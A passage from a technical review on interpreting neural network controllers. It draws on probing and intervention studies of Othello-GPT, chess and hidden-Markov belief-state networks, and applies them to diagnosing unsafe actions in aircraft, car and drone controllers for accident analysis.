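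A tree could accurately predict a neuron that had little effect on the network's output, so the researchers also intervened on the neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, but its accuracy fell sharply when they switched the same neurons off, especially those in the sixth and seventh layers.

They then ran a more specific test. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and disabled the neurons whose rules matched it. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The results below exclude the squares around the centre, where the effect was less specific.

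| Effect of disabling the neurons for one pattern | Move legal through that pattern | Move legal through another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below a tenth of its former value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below a hundredth of its former value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The paper describes the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger for the targeted pattern. That holds for the most severe drops in probability, but the average drop was only twice as large. The recovered rules are part of the network's computation, but they are incomplete. In about two-thirds of the targeted cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal.

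The trees best describe neurons in the layers that compute which moves are legal. The earlier layers, which build and update the board, spread this work across neurons in ways the trees capture less well. An analyst investigating a controller would usually want the update rule more than the rule for legal moves. A tree can also test only facts that someone supplied, and supplying them is easy for Othello but much harder for a runway.

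### Noticing a move that breaks the rules

An analyst who can't read a rule may still be able to tell when something breaks it. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of the sixth layer, using three classes of illegal move:

- placing a disc on an occupied square;
- placing a disc on an empty square where it traps nothing;
- making a move that would be legal only for the other player.

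A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Another linear probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares, even though a player needs to know less about the board to spot that violation than the others.

Both probes need labelled examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations *z* travel from one move to the next, and compares that distance with its mean μ and standard deviation σ at the same move number in legal games:

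$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\left(\bar g_{\text{after}} - \bar g_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{after}}$ is the average of *g* over move *t* and the next three moves, and $\bar g_{\text{before}}$ is its average over the four moves before *t*. The score $S_t$ is high when the activations start to move in unusually short steps at move *t*. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The researchers report an AUROC of about 0.68 overall, with 0.76 for illegal moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 0.75 for the best of eight autoencoders, though this may be slightly too high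 because the researchers picked the best one using the same games. The legal-or-illegal probe, which was trained on labels, reached 0.94.

At its most balanced threshold on the raw activations, the detector catches 66 percent of illegal moves but also flags about a third of legal ones. If illegal moves are rare, nearly all the moves it flags will be legal.

The formula also can't flag a move in time to stop it, because it uses the activations at move *t* and the next three moves. A score for the command that shut off a lander's engines would arrive after the engines had stopped. The probes use only the activations up to the move being checked, so in principle engineers could run a proposed command through the network and check it before sending it.

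The researchers created the illegal moves in these tests by taking legal games, replacing one move with an illegal one and leaving the later moves as they were, so the detector's window includes moves meant for a different board. They compared each illegal replacement with a legal replacement in the same game, which reduces this problem without removing it. The results therefore show that the network's activations respond to an abnormal input, but not that they reveal when the network itself is about to break a rule. Othello-GPT broke rules in 115 of 1,000 games when its moves were drawn at random from its predictions, and those games would make a better test.

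A detector like this one, which responds to abnormal inputs, might still help an investigator find the moment in a log when the process stopped behaving as the network had learned to predict. A jammed elevator or a stuck sensor, for example, produces a sequence of readings that the normal rules don't allow.

### Same state, same future

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test a network's rules without looking at its activations. They assume that the process has a finite number of states and that the current state and the step taken determine the next state. Othello and driving around a street map both fit this description.

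The usual test is whether the network's next step is legal, but this can be far too easy to pass. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes no mistakes until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, it picks a valid column in more than 99 percent of states.

A better test follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. In the smallest set of states that describes a process, any two states differ in which sequences of steps can follow them, although the difference may appear only after many steps. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare these sequences, called continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1 percent.

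Sequence compression tests the network on pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 0 if the network accepts at least one continuation after one history but rejects it after the other, and 1 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

Sequence distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. Let *D* be the set of continuations that are possible after the first history but not the second, and let the boundary *B* contain the members of *D* that don't begin with a shorter member. Both sets have a true version, from the rules, and a version from the network:

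$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{true}} \cap D_{\text{net}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{net}} \cap D_{\text{true}}|}{|B_{\text{net}}|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the network respects. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

A small example is a board with two columns, A and B, that hold two discs each. The histories AB and BA both leave one disc in each column, so a network that accepts A after AB but not after BA scores 0 for compression on that pair. The histories AB and AA lead to different states. After AB, the game can continue with A then B, or B then A. After AA, column A is full, so the game can only continue with B then B. The true boundary between AB and AA is therefore {A, BA}.

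A network might correctly reject A immediately after AA but accept it again once a player has moved to B. It would then accept BA after both AB and AA, so it would capture only one of the two differences and its recall would be 1/2. Its own boundary would be {A}, which is a real difference, so its precision would be 1. Checking only the next move after AB and AA would not reveal the error.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic, and the third from random walks. All three chose a valid next turn almost 100 percent of the time. Linear probes decoded the current intersection correctly in 91, 92 and 99 percent of cases, respectively. The researchers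 also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

To test whether the scores mattered in practice, they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random valid one, and the network had to continue from there. The last three columns give the share of complete routes or games with no invalid step.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance |
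|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, imitated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The first row shows that a probe can decode a network's position accurately even when the network has a poor map of where it can go from there. The probe was right nine times out of ten and the network's routes were nearly faultless, but one unexpected turn often sent the network down streets that don't exist.

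Even the network trained on random walks had an inaccurate map. Its compression precision was perfect when the researchers looked one step ahead but fell to 0.50 when they looked further. To draw the street map that its directions implied, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions with the same rate of random errors was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the inaccuracy.

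Othello-GPT's rules look much more accurate when it has trained on synthetic games. Its many local heuristics evidently together approximate the real rules, even for sequences of moves that a sensible player would avoid. Testing the network on such detours is a mild form of the soundness tests that researchers have since run on chess networks.

A network can score low on compression without being at fault if the history contains information that the analyst left out of the state. Karvonen's chess networks estimated the players' skill from their moves, and a network that did so for championship Othello could justifiably predict different moves from the same board. Such missing information can't explain the detour results, since a move's legality doesn't depend on who is playing.

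Compression is the more useful of the two tests for a controller. If two histories leave an aircraft in the same state, with the same sensor evidence about that state, the controller should give the same brake command after both. Distinction is harder to apply because a controller should often give the same command in different states. An engineer can test compression in a simulator without decoding the network's internal representations, but a failure shows only that some part of the history is affecting the command when it shouldn't. Finding which rule is responsible still requires examining those representations.

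### What a network carries over to a new task

A network could also follow the rules of its training task without having learned anything it could apply elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by giving a trained network a little new data and examining how it generalises. For Othello, they give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly train the network to predict the labels from a small sample of games. They repeat this with many random labellings, then compare the network's answers for pairs of games it did not see:

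$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same board})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different boards})$$

A network that generalises by board should score high on both R-IB and D-IB. IB stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others, and R and D stand for respecting and distinguishing states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network that Othello-GPT is, scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB after training on Othello. The same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to use the board on a new task. In four other designs, Othello training raised R-IB and lowered D-IB.

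Networks were more likely to wrongly give two different boards the same answer when the boards allowed the same legal moves. A network trained to output the board itself often produced one with some discs wrong but the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks recover enough of the board to determine the next move, and they consider the neuron-level evidence for heuristics consistent with this.

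They also tested a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, which predicted later positions almost perfectly. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, but the search gave a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ for one sample of solar systems and a different formula for each of four other samples, none of them close to Newton's. A network given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

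This test bears less directly on accident analysis than the 2024 tests because it changes the network's weights. A deployed controller usually has fixed weights, and an investigator wants to know which rules it is following now, not which it would learn next. The result also doesn't contradict the board edits on Othello-GPT, which showed that the network uses individual squares to predict legal moves. The Othello networks here may also have been worse at predicting legal moves, since the paper gives their rate of legal top predictions as about 90 percent in one passage and nearly 100 percent in another.

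But the grouping by legal moves suggests that a network may merge states it will later need to distinguish. Suppose that in training, a stopped aircraft and one whose wheels had briefly locked both required releasing the brakes. The network could treat them as one state without making any errors in training. If engineers later used it on an aircraft where the two cases required different commands, or trained it further to control something else as well, the missing distinction could become dangerous. An analyst can check for this beforehand by listing the states that share a correct command in training and testing whether the network distinguishes them.

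### Working out which rules are in force

A real process can switch between sets of rules. For example, an aircraft responds differently when its flight-control system changes mode, and a controller may have to infer the change from the aircraft's response. Chawla and colleagues built a version of this problem by training single networks on two games at once. The networks received only lists of moves, with half of the lists from each game and no labels identifying the game.

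In one pairing, the second game was standard Othello with a different update rule: when a move traps a line of discs, only the two at the ends flip. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. After such an opening *s*, the best prediction for a move *x* combines the two possibilities:

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}$$

Here $P(g \mid s)$ is the probability that the game is *g*, and $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves if the game is *g*. The fraction spreads the probability evenly over those moves.

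The network handled both games almost perfectly and represented their boards in mostly the same way. Directions from a probe fitted to one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as directions from a probe fitted to that other game. The two representations differed mainly on squares whose contents were likely to differ between the games.

A separate signal indicated which game was in progress. From the fifth layer on, a probe could estimate the probability of each game to within about 10 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues traced the signal to the neurons in the fourth and fifth layers and one attention head in the fifth. They steered those components towards one game or the other during ambiguous openings, and measured how the network divided its probability among moves that were legal in only one of the games. Standard Othello's share was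 48 percent without steering, 68 percent with steering towards standard Othello and 1 percent with steering towards the other game. Steering a different attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

A related experiment shifted the activations of the fifth layer towards the variant. The predicted moves then followed the variant's rules more closely, while the decoded board hardly changed. An analyst who read only the decoded board would have missed the reason for the new predictions. An analyst studying a controller with several modes needs probes for both the mode and the state.

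Ordinary performance tests could miss a fault here too. When the researchers disabled the part of the network that tells the games apart, the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9 to 96.4 percent. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 percent.

The network behaved differently when the second game was less like Othello. In this variant, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Random play soon produces a move that standard Othello forbids, so of 20 million training games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe of the fifth layer decoded the standard board with 99 percent accuracy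 and the variant's board with only 67 percent. Standard Othello was the right prediction because such variant games were so rare in training, but the network had largely stopped tracking the variant's board.

Steering the fifth layer no longer had any effect. The researchers had to intervene in the second or third layer, which raised the accuracy for the variant's board to 77 percent at best. They tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, on one small design, so a network trained on many modes might behave differently. If the pattern holds for controllers, a network trained mostly on normal flight could select the normal rules in its earliest layers, even after the aircraft had entered a rare mode consistent with its sensor readings. Engineers would then have to look for the error in those layers, well before the ones where the aircraft's state is easiest to decode.

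## Beliefs about a process the controller cannot fully see

A list of Othello moves determines the board, so a probe's reading of a square is either right or wrong. Few real controllers have that much information. A car's computer may have to estimate whether the next lane is occupied using a sensor that sometimes misses vehicles, so at best it can represent how likely each possibility is. If it represents the lane as probably clear when a car is there, the error could lie in the sensor or in how the network interpreted the sensor data. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a standard for what the controller should have believed given its observations.

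### The belief state and its update

Probability theory supplies that standard. A belief state *b* is a probability distribution over the possible states of a process, given every observation *o* and action *a* so far:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The controller can compute each belief state from the one before, without storing the whole history. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives

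$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'')\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}$$

*T* is the transition model, the probability that the process moves from one state to another. *O* is the observation model, the probability of each reading in each state. The sum over *s* applies *T* to the old belief to predict the next state. Multiplying by *O* gives more weight to the states that best explain the reading, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the correct posterior, the belief justified by the evidence.

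Suppose the lane is equally likely to be occupied or clear, and the sensor is right 80 percent of the time in either case. It reads "clear":

$$P(\text{occupied} \mid \text{"clear"}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.2$$

If the lane can't change, a second independent "clear" reading lowers the probability that it is occupied from 0.2 to about 0.06. If there is a 10 percent chance between readings that an empty lane fills or an occupied one empties, the probability rises to 0.26 before the second reading, which then lowers it only to about 0.08. A controller with a wrong transition model can therefore reach a wrong belief even if its sensor is good.

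### Decoding a belief state from a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in a network trained only to predict. They point out that in games such as Othello and chess, each belief state is just a board, so they needed a process with hidden states and used Mess3, which has three. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs A, B or C, like a reading from an imperfect sensor, and 85 percent of the time the letter belongs to its current state.

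The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations per layer, to predict the next letter. It receives no information about the hidden states.
2. Run every possible sequence of up to ten letters through the network and record the activations *a*.
3. Use the known rules to compute the correct posterior *b* after each sequence.
4. Fit a linear map $b \approx Wa + c$ that minimises the squared error.

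Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. The correct posteriors for Mess3 form an intricate fractal, and the decoded posteriors formed nearly the same one. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the decoded posteriors were typically off by about 0.02.

The researchers ran several controls because a linear map with many inputs can sometimes fit a pattern that isn't there. A map fitted on 20 percent of the cases did about as well on the other 80 percent. The error fell gradually as the network trained. When they shuffled the posteriors among the sequences and fitted the map again, the new map placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

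These controls don't rule out that the network represents only the next-letter prediction it was trained to make, because in Mess3 a linear formula converts the correct next-letter probabilities into the belief state. A second process repeatedly outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It avoids this problem because many of its belief states give the same next-bit prediction. Distances between decoded belief states still closely matched distances between the correct ones, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95, but they matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

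This network therefore kept distinctions that didn't affect its next output, whereas the Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues retrained tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. However, the full belief state could be decoded only by combining activations from all the layers, so an analyst who probed one layer at a time could have concluded that it was missing. The researchers also did not test whether the network reaches its beliefs by Bayesian updating, and their processes had at most five hidden states.

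### Partial and separate beliefs

Later work shows that the activations can depart from the correct posterior in regular ways. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined a single-layer transformer trained on Mess3 at two points. Its final activations matched the correct posteriors, but the activations halfway through formed a different fractal. At that point, the attention heads have brought in information from earlier letters but can't apply Bayes' rule to them in order. They add a separate correction for each letter $z_i$ to the starting probability of a state *s*:

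$$P(s) + \sum_i \left[P(s \mid z_i) - P(s)\right]$$

This formula computes each correction as if its letter were the only evidence. For two "clear" readings of an unchanging lane, it starts at 0.5 and subtracts 0.3 twice, which gives −0.1, but the correct posterior is 0.06. The rest of the layer fixes such errors, so an analyst who probed only the halfway point could mistake an unfinished calculation for a false belief.

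*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on data from five hidden processes running at once. A network needs 242 dimensions to represent every combination of the processes' states, but only 10 to keep a separate belief about each process. The trained networks used about 10, which loses no information when the processes are independent. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate beliefs did lose information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only with further training. Early in training, a driving network could similarly have reasonable beliefs about the lane and about whether its sensor works, without representing that a "clear" reading from a broken sensor is worthless.

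### Language models and less artificial data

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models instead of small networks, without training them further. The models read sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct posteriors with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

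Balcells and colleagues also inserted different belief states into the activations for the last ten letters. When they did this in the later layers, the predictions moved towards those the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce the same shift. But a belief state also contains a next-letter prediction, and they acknowledge that this prediction alone could explain the shift.

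Two of the researchers' other results make the high R² values less reassuring. Probes also scored surprisingly well on some sequences with no long-range structure. In most cases, the researchers could extract better predictions from the intermediate activations than the model produced, so a probe may recover a better belief than the one that determines a network's output.

The fit is weaker in ordinary text, where the hidden variable is only one of many influences on the words. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while shifting its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, and it changed to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A small transformer trained on the text learned to track the state, but R² was only 0.49. The probe's most probable state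 was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction changed the writing.

A similar drop occurs in poker. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on two million simulated hands. A non-linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, which follows from the visible cards, with about 98 percent accuracy. Its estimates of the player's chance of winning, which also depends on cards the player can't see, had a correlation of only 0.59 with values from simulation. Even a perfect estimate of that chance would not recover the full belief state, because many distributions over the opponents' cards give the same chance of winning.

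### Agents that choose actions

The networks so far made predictions, but in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied agents that act. The agents were recurrent networks, which update a list of activations called the hidden state after each observation. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning to estimate the future reward of each action. In theory, an agent needs only the belief state to act optimally, so a good hidden state might contain similar information.

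In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and has to remember it to find the treasure at the far end. In another, it climbs a mountain using only noisy altitude readings. The researchers measured mutual information, the number of bits of information the hidden state contains about the correct posterior. Mutual information rose during training along with the agents' rewards. In a 50-step corridor, its correlation with reward was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

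The correct belief in that corridor is always certain, so the task tests memory more than the handling of uncertainty. The correlation was 0.55 when 30 percent of moves went in a random direction, and about 0.6 on the mountain.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that had no bearing on the reward, and information about those variables fell as training continued. This is a warning for hazard analysts, because a network trained on a reward that leaves out a hazard may not keep a belief about that hazard. Information about the relevant variables was also lower when the researchers made the agents act more randomly than usual, which matters because an accident may well follow an unusual history.

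Mutual information can't show whether a belief has the right strength. A network that represented every probability of 0.2 as 0.02 could score just as high if it kept different beliefs distinct.

Two later projects compared networks with the posterior more directly. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward in tasks modelled on experiments with mice. In one task, an odour signalled a reward that failed to arrive 10 percent of the time. A linear map from the activations accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the correct beliefs, compared with 41 percent before training. Smaller networks estimated reward just as well, although their activations were less belief-like.

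Kuo, Dabney and colleagues argue that decoding measures only correlation (*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, 2025). Their stricter test maps the agent's internal states to correct belief states and back, then checks whether the two systems change in the same way and earn the same reward. Ordinary agents did worse on this test than agents with an added module that predicted upcoming observations and rewards, even in tasks where both acted optimally, so good performance is weak evidence that an agent's beliefs are correct.

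### Separating inadequate feedback from misreading

Suppose a car is in the lane from the earlier example. The sensor has read "clear" once, so the correct posterior is 0.2. An analyst probes the network at that moment.

If the decoded belief is 0.2, it is the best estimate the reading allows, even though it favours the wrong state. The feedback was inadequate, which makes this a class 2 scenario, and the engineers need a better sensor or a second one.

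If the decoded belief is 0.02, the network has estimated a one-in-five risk as one in fifty. It processed its feedback incorrectly, which points to a class 1 scenario, so the engineers should examine the controller's internals.

The feedback in the second case can count as adequate even though it pointed to the wrong state, because it was good enough for a safe decision. One of Kuo and colleagues' tasks shows why. An agent chooses between two doors, and gains 10 if it finds treasure or loses 100 if it finds a tiger. It can also listen for the tiger first, which loses it 1. Opening a door beats doing nothing, on average, only if the chance of a tiger behind it is below 1 in 11. With similar stakes on the road, a controller with a belief of 0.2 should wait for another reading, while one with a belief of 0.02 would change lanes. If it changed lanes at 0.2, the analyst would have to examine how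 it chose the action.

A belief of 0.02 could have more than one cause. The network might treat the sensor as 98 percent reliable, or it might weigh the sensor correctly but start from a 7.5 percent chance that the lane is occupied, perhaps because it trained on quiet roads. The engineers can distinguish these explanations by simulating an "occupied" reading. The belief should rise to 0.98 under the first explanation but only to about 0.25 under the second, compared with a correct posterior of 0.8.

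The test can also reveal a misreading before anyone is hurt. If the lane happened to be clear, an estimate of 0.02 would be closer to the truth than 0.2 and would score better on simple accuracy. Comparing the estimate with the posterior shows that the network was overconfident and was close to the truth only by chance.

The same comparison works on averages. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a memory's error rate with that of an ideal decoder, which picks the most probable state under the correct posterior and so makes the fewest possible errors. In Jerpelea's experiment, the ideal observer was wrong 23.8 percent of the time, so the evidence accounts for errors at that rate. The probe's guesses were wrong another 18.5 percent of the time. Those additional errors come from the network or the probe, although the network also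 lacked the observer's exact knowledge of the process.

### Knowing the right answer and reading the network's answer

The comparison requires a known observation model, transition model, and starting probabilities. A sensor's reliability rarely stays fixed in use. If a lane sensor's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 91.7 percent, as in Negri's warehouse scenario, the correct posterior probability that the lane is blocked after one "clear" reading would rise from 0.018 to 0.083. A decoded belief of 0.02 would be about right before the drop and about four times too low after it, even if the network had not changed.

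Readings may also share errors. A camera that misses a car in one frame will often miss it in the next. An analyst who treated ten such frames as independent would compute a posterior that was far too confident, and a network that correctly allowed for the shared errors would then appear to misread its feedback.

Even with a known model, calculating the exact belief is often impractical. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason agents learn a compressed summary of their history instead. For their mountain task, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the posterior with a particle filter, which simulates many possible states and gives more weight to those that best explain the readings. They could do this because they knew the task's equations.

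The comparison also requires a calibrated probe, one that outputs 0.02 when the network treats the risk as 0.02. Probes fitted in the usual way can hide the network's errors. Suppose a network consistently treats a risk of 0.2 as 0.02. A probe trained to output the correct posterior will learn to map those activations to 0.2, so its output won't show the error. Training the probe on the true state of the lane has the same problem, because the lane really is occupied in a fifth of those cases. A high R² shows that the activations carry the evidence, but the network may still give that evidence the wrong weight.

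The analyst therefore needs a scale that doesn't depend on the correct answer, which a predictor's own output can provide. Balcells and colleagues compared the network's predictions after each edit with those implied by the inserted belief. An analyst could use the same comparison to check what belief a decoded 0.02 corresponds to in the network's predictions. A controller that outputs only "change lanes" or "stay" gives the analyst much less to compare.

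Designers can avoid some of this work by building the belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual hidden state with an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and the agent uses both to choose its actions. An engineer could read them directly, but would still have to check whether the uncertainty was correct.

Known observation models and calibrated probes rarely exist together outside small artificial tasks. In the experiments that compared activations with a correct posterior, the researchers had built the process or chosen one with known equations. Shai and colleagues warned in 2024 that computing the posterior becomes intractable as processes grow. In a driving simulator, engineers can set the sensor errors, so the observation model is known and a particle filter can approximate the correct belief. They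 would still have to establish that a decoded probability of 0.02 reflects the weight the network gives the risk.

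## Deciding whether a wrong action came from a wrong belief

Suppose a neural network leaves an aircraft's brakes off while the aircraft rolls down the runway, and a probe decodes "stopped" from the network's activations. A false belief is only one possible explanation. To test it, an analyst has to compare the true state, the decoded state and the action, and then intervene on the network.

### The procedure

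The analyst starts with an unsafe action and a record of the true state at that moment, usually from a simulator:

1. Decode the variables that matter to the action, and note any that differ from the true state.
2. Ask whether the action would have been safe if the decoded state had been true.
3. If the decoded state is wrong and the action would have been safe in it, suspect the process model. Correct the decoded state by intervention, and see whether the action becomes safe.
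4. If the decoded state is right and the action is still unsafe, set the state to other values and see whether the action changes. If it does, suspect the control algorithm. If it never does, the probe is probably reading a copy of the state that the network doesn't use.

In the brake example, not braking would have been safe if the decoded state, "stopped", had been true. The analyst therefore tests whether this false belief contributed to the error by changing "stopped" to "moving" in the activations. If the network then brakes, the belief contributed, though it may not have been the only cause.

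Step 2 keeps the analyst from blaming a wrong action on any false belief that happens to turn up. A network might represent the runway as 200 metres longer than it is, but leaving the brakes off at full speed would be dangerous on the longer runway too. The analyst should correct the length in the network's representation anyway. If the brakes stay off, the control algorithm needs examining. The false belief still needs fixing because it could cause an accident on another landing.

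Two errors can also cancel each other. A drone's network might represent trees as a metre closer than they are and also follow a rule that leaves too little clearance. The drone would fly safely until an engineer corrected the distance. If correcting a belief makes an action worse, the belief was probably compensating for a fault in the control algorithm. Analysts who decode only the moments before accidents will miss errors that cancel, so it helps to decode some safe runs too.

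A process model includes rules for how the state changes, so it can be wrong even when the decoded state is correct. The drone's network may represent its distance from a tree correctly but predict that the drone will respond in wind as it would in still air. Step 4 would lead the analyst to blame the control algorithm, although STPA counts the wrong prediction as a process-model flaw. The analyst therefore has to test the network's rules for how the drone moves before blaming how the network chooses actions.

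Correcting the network's belief may have no effect on its action because later layers undo the edit, as happened in Othello-GPT. An analyst should show that the same kind of edit can change the network's commands in ordinary cases before treating a lack of change as evidence that the wrong belief didn't cause the action.

### The carrier landing

In the carrier-landing example, a drone with little fuel aborts its landing because its software overestimates the crosswind. Suppose a neural network had been flying. The true crosswind is 15 knots, the limit for landing is 20, and a probe reads 25 from the activations. This error could explain the abort because it puts the crosswind above the limit. A reading of 19 knots would also be wrong, but it wouldn't explain the abort.

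Step 2 has no clear answer here because, in a real 25-knot crosswind, aborting could leave the aircraft without enough fuel for another approach, while landing could end in a crash. The analyst should test the two variables separately. If correcting the represented wind to 15 knots makes the network land, the false belief contributed to the abort. The analyst can then restore the represented wind to 25 knots and lower the represented fuel in stages. If the network still aborts at every fuel level, it gives fuel no weight, and a better estimate of the wind would not fix that fault.

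Correcting the belief shows that it affected the action, but not how it arose. The aircraft had no wind measurement from the landing site, so 25 knots may have been the best estimate possible from its inputs. Comparing the decoded belief with the correct posterior given those inputs would help the engineers decide whether to add a sensor or retrain the network.

Suppose the probe had read 15 knots and the aircraft had aborted anyway. The analyst would raise and lower the represented wind during other approaches. If the network aborted above some value, it would be using the wind estimate, and the likely fault would be a limit set too low or a rule about something else. If its decisions didn't change, the analyst would next look for another wind estimate elsewhere in the network.

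### How often the probe itself is wrong

The procedure depends on knowing when the decoded state is wrong, and probes make enough mistakes to spoil this. If errors on different squares are independent, a probe with accuracy *a* per square decodes a full 64-square board correctly with probability $a^{64}$:

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53, \qquad 0.999^{64} \approx 0.94$$

If errors on different squares were independent, a probe that is right 99 percent of the time on each square would misread at least one square on nearly half of all boards. Real errors tend to cluster, so more boards are entirely correct, but the others have more errors each.

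The effect on blame can be large. Let *q* be the share of unsafe actions in which the network really had a false belief, and *e* the share of correct beliefs that the probe misreads. If the probe always shows a mismatch when the belief is false, the chance that a given mismatch is real is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e}$$

Suppose false beliefs accompany one unsafe action in five. With 99 percent accuracy per square, *e* is 0.47 and only 35 percent of the mismatches are real. With 99.9 percent accuracy, *e* is 0.06 and 80 percent are real.

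An analyst can improve these odds by checking only the variables that bear on the action. If a bishop's move depends on five squares, a probe with 99 percent accuracy classifies all five correctly 95 percent of the time. But the squares that matter are often hard to classify. One chess probe discussed below classified 95.5 percent of all squares correctly, but only 88.1 percent when its researchers left out the empty squares it had classified correctly. At that rate, it would classify all five squares correctly only 53 percent of the time.

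Running the same comparison on safe actions in similar states also helps. If the probe's readout differs from the true state as often before safe actions as before unsafe ones, the difference does little to explain the unsafe actions. A brake controller with five relevant variables is easier to check than a chessboard, but the analyst still needs to know the probe's error rate in conditions like those of the accident, such as a skid.

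### What an illegal move reveals by itself

Before researchers fitted board probes to chess networks, they tried to infer the fault from the kind of illegal move. For *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, they gave networks the first 51 to 100 moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, and asked for the square where it would end. They divided the illegal answers into four categories:

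- Unreachable: no kind of piece could move between the two squares.
- Syntax: the piece on the starting square can't move that way, which suggests that the network has lost track of which piece is there.
- Path obstruction: another piece is in the way. The network may have lost track of that piece, or it may not have learned that the path must be clear.
- Pseudo-legal: the move leaves the player's own king in check.

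Unreachable squares were rare. The other three errors fell at different rates as the training set grew. These are the counts from 1,000 positions, using the piece that actually moved next in the game:

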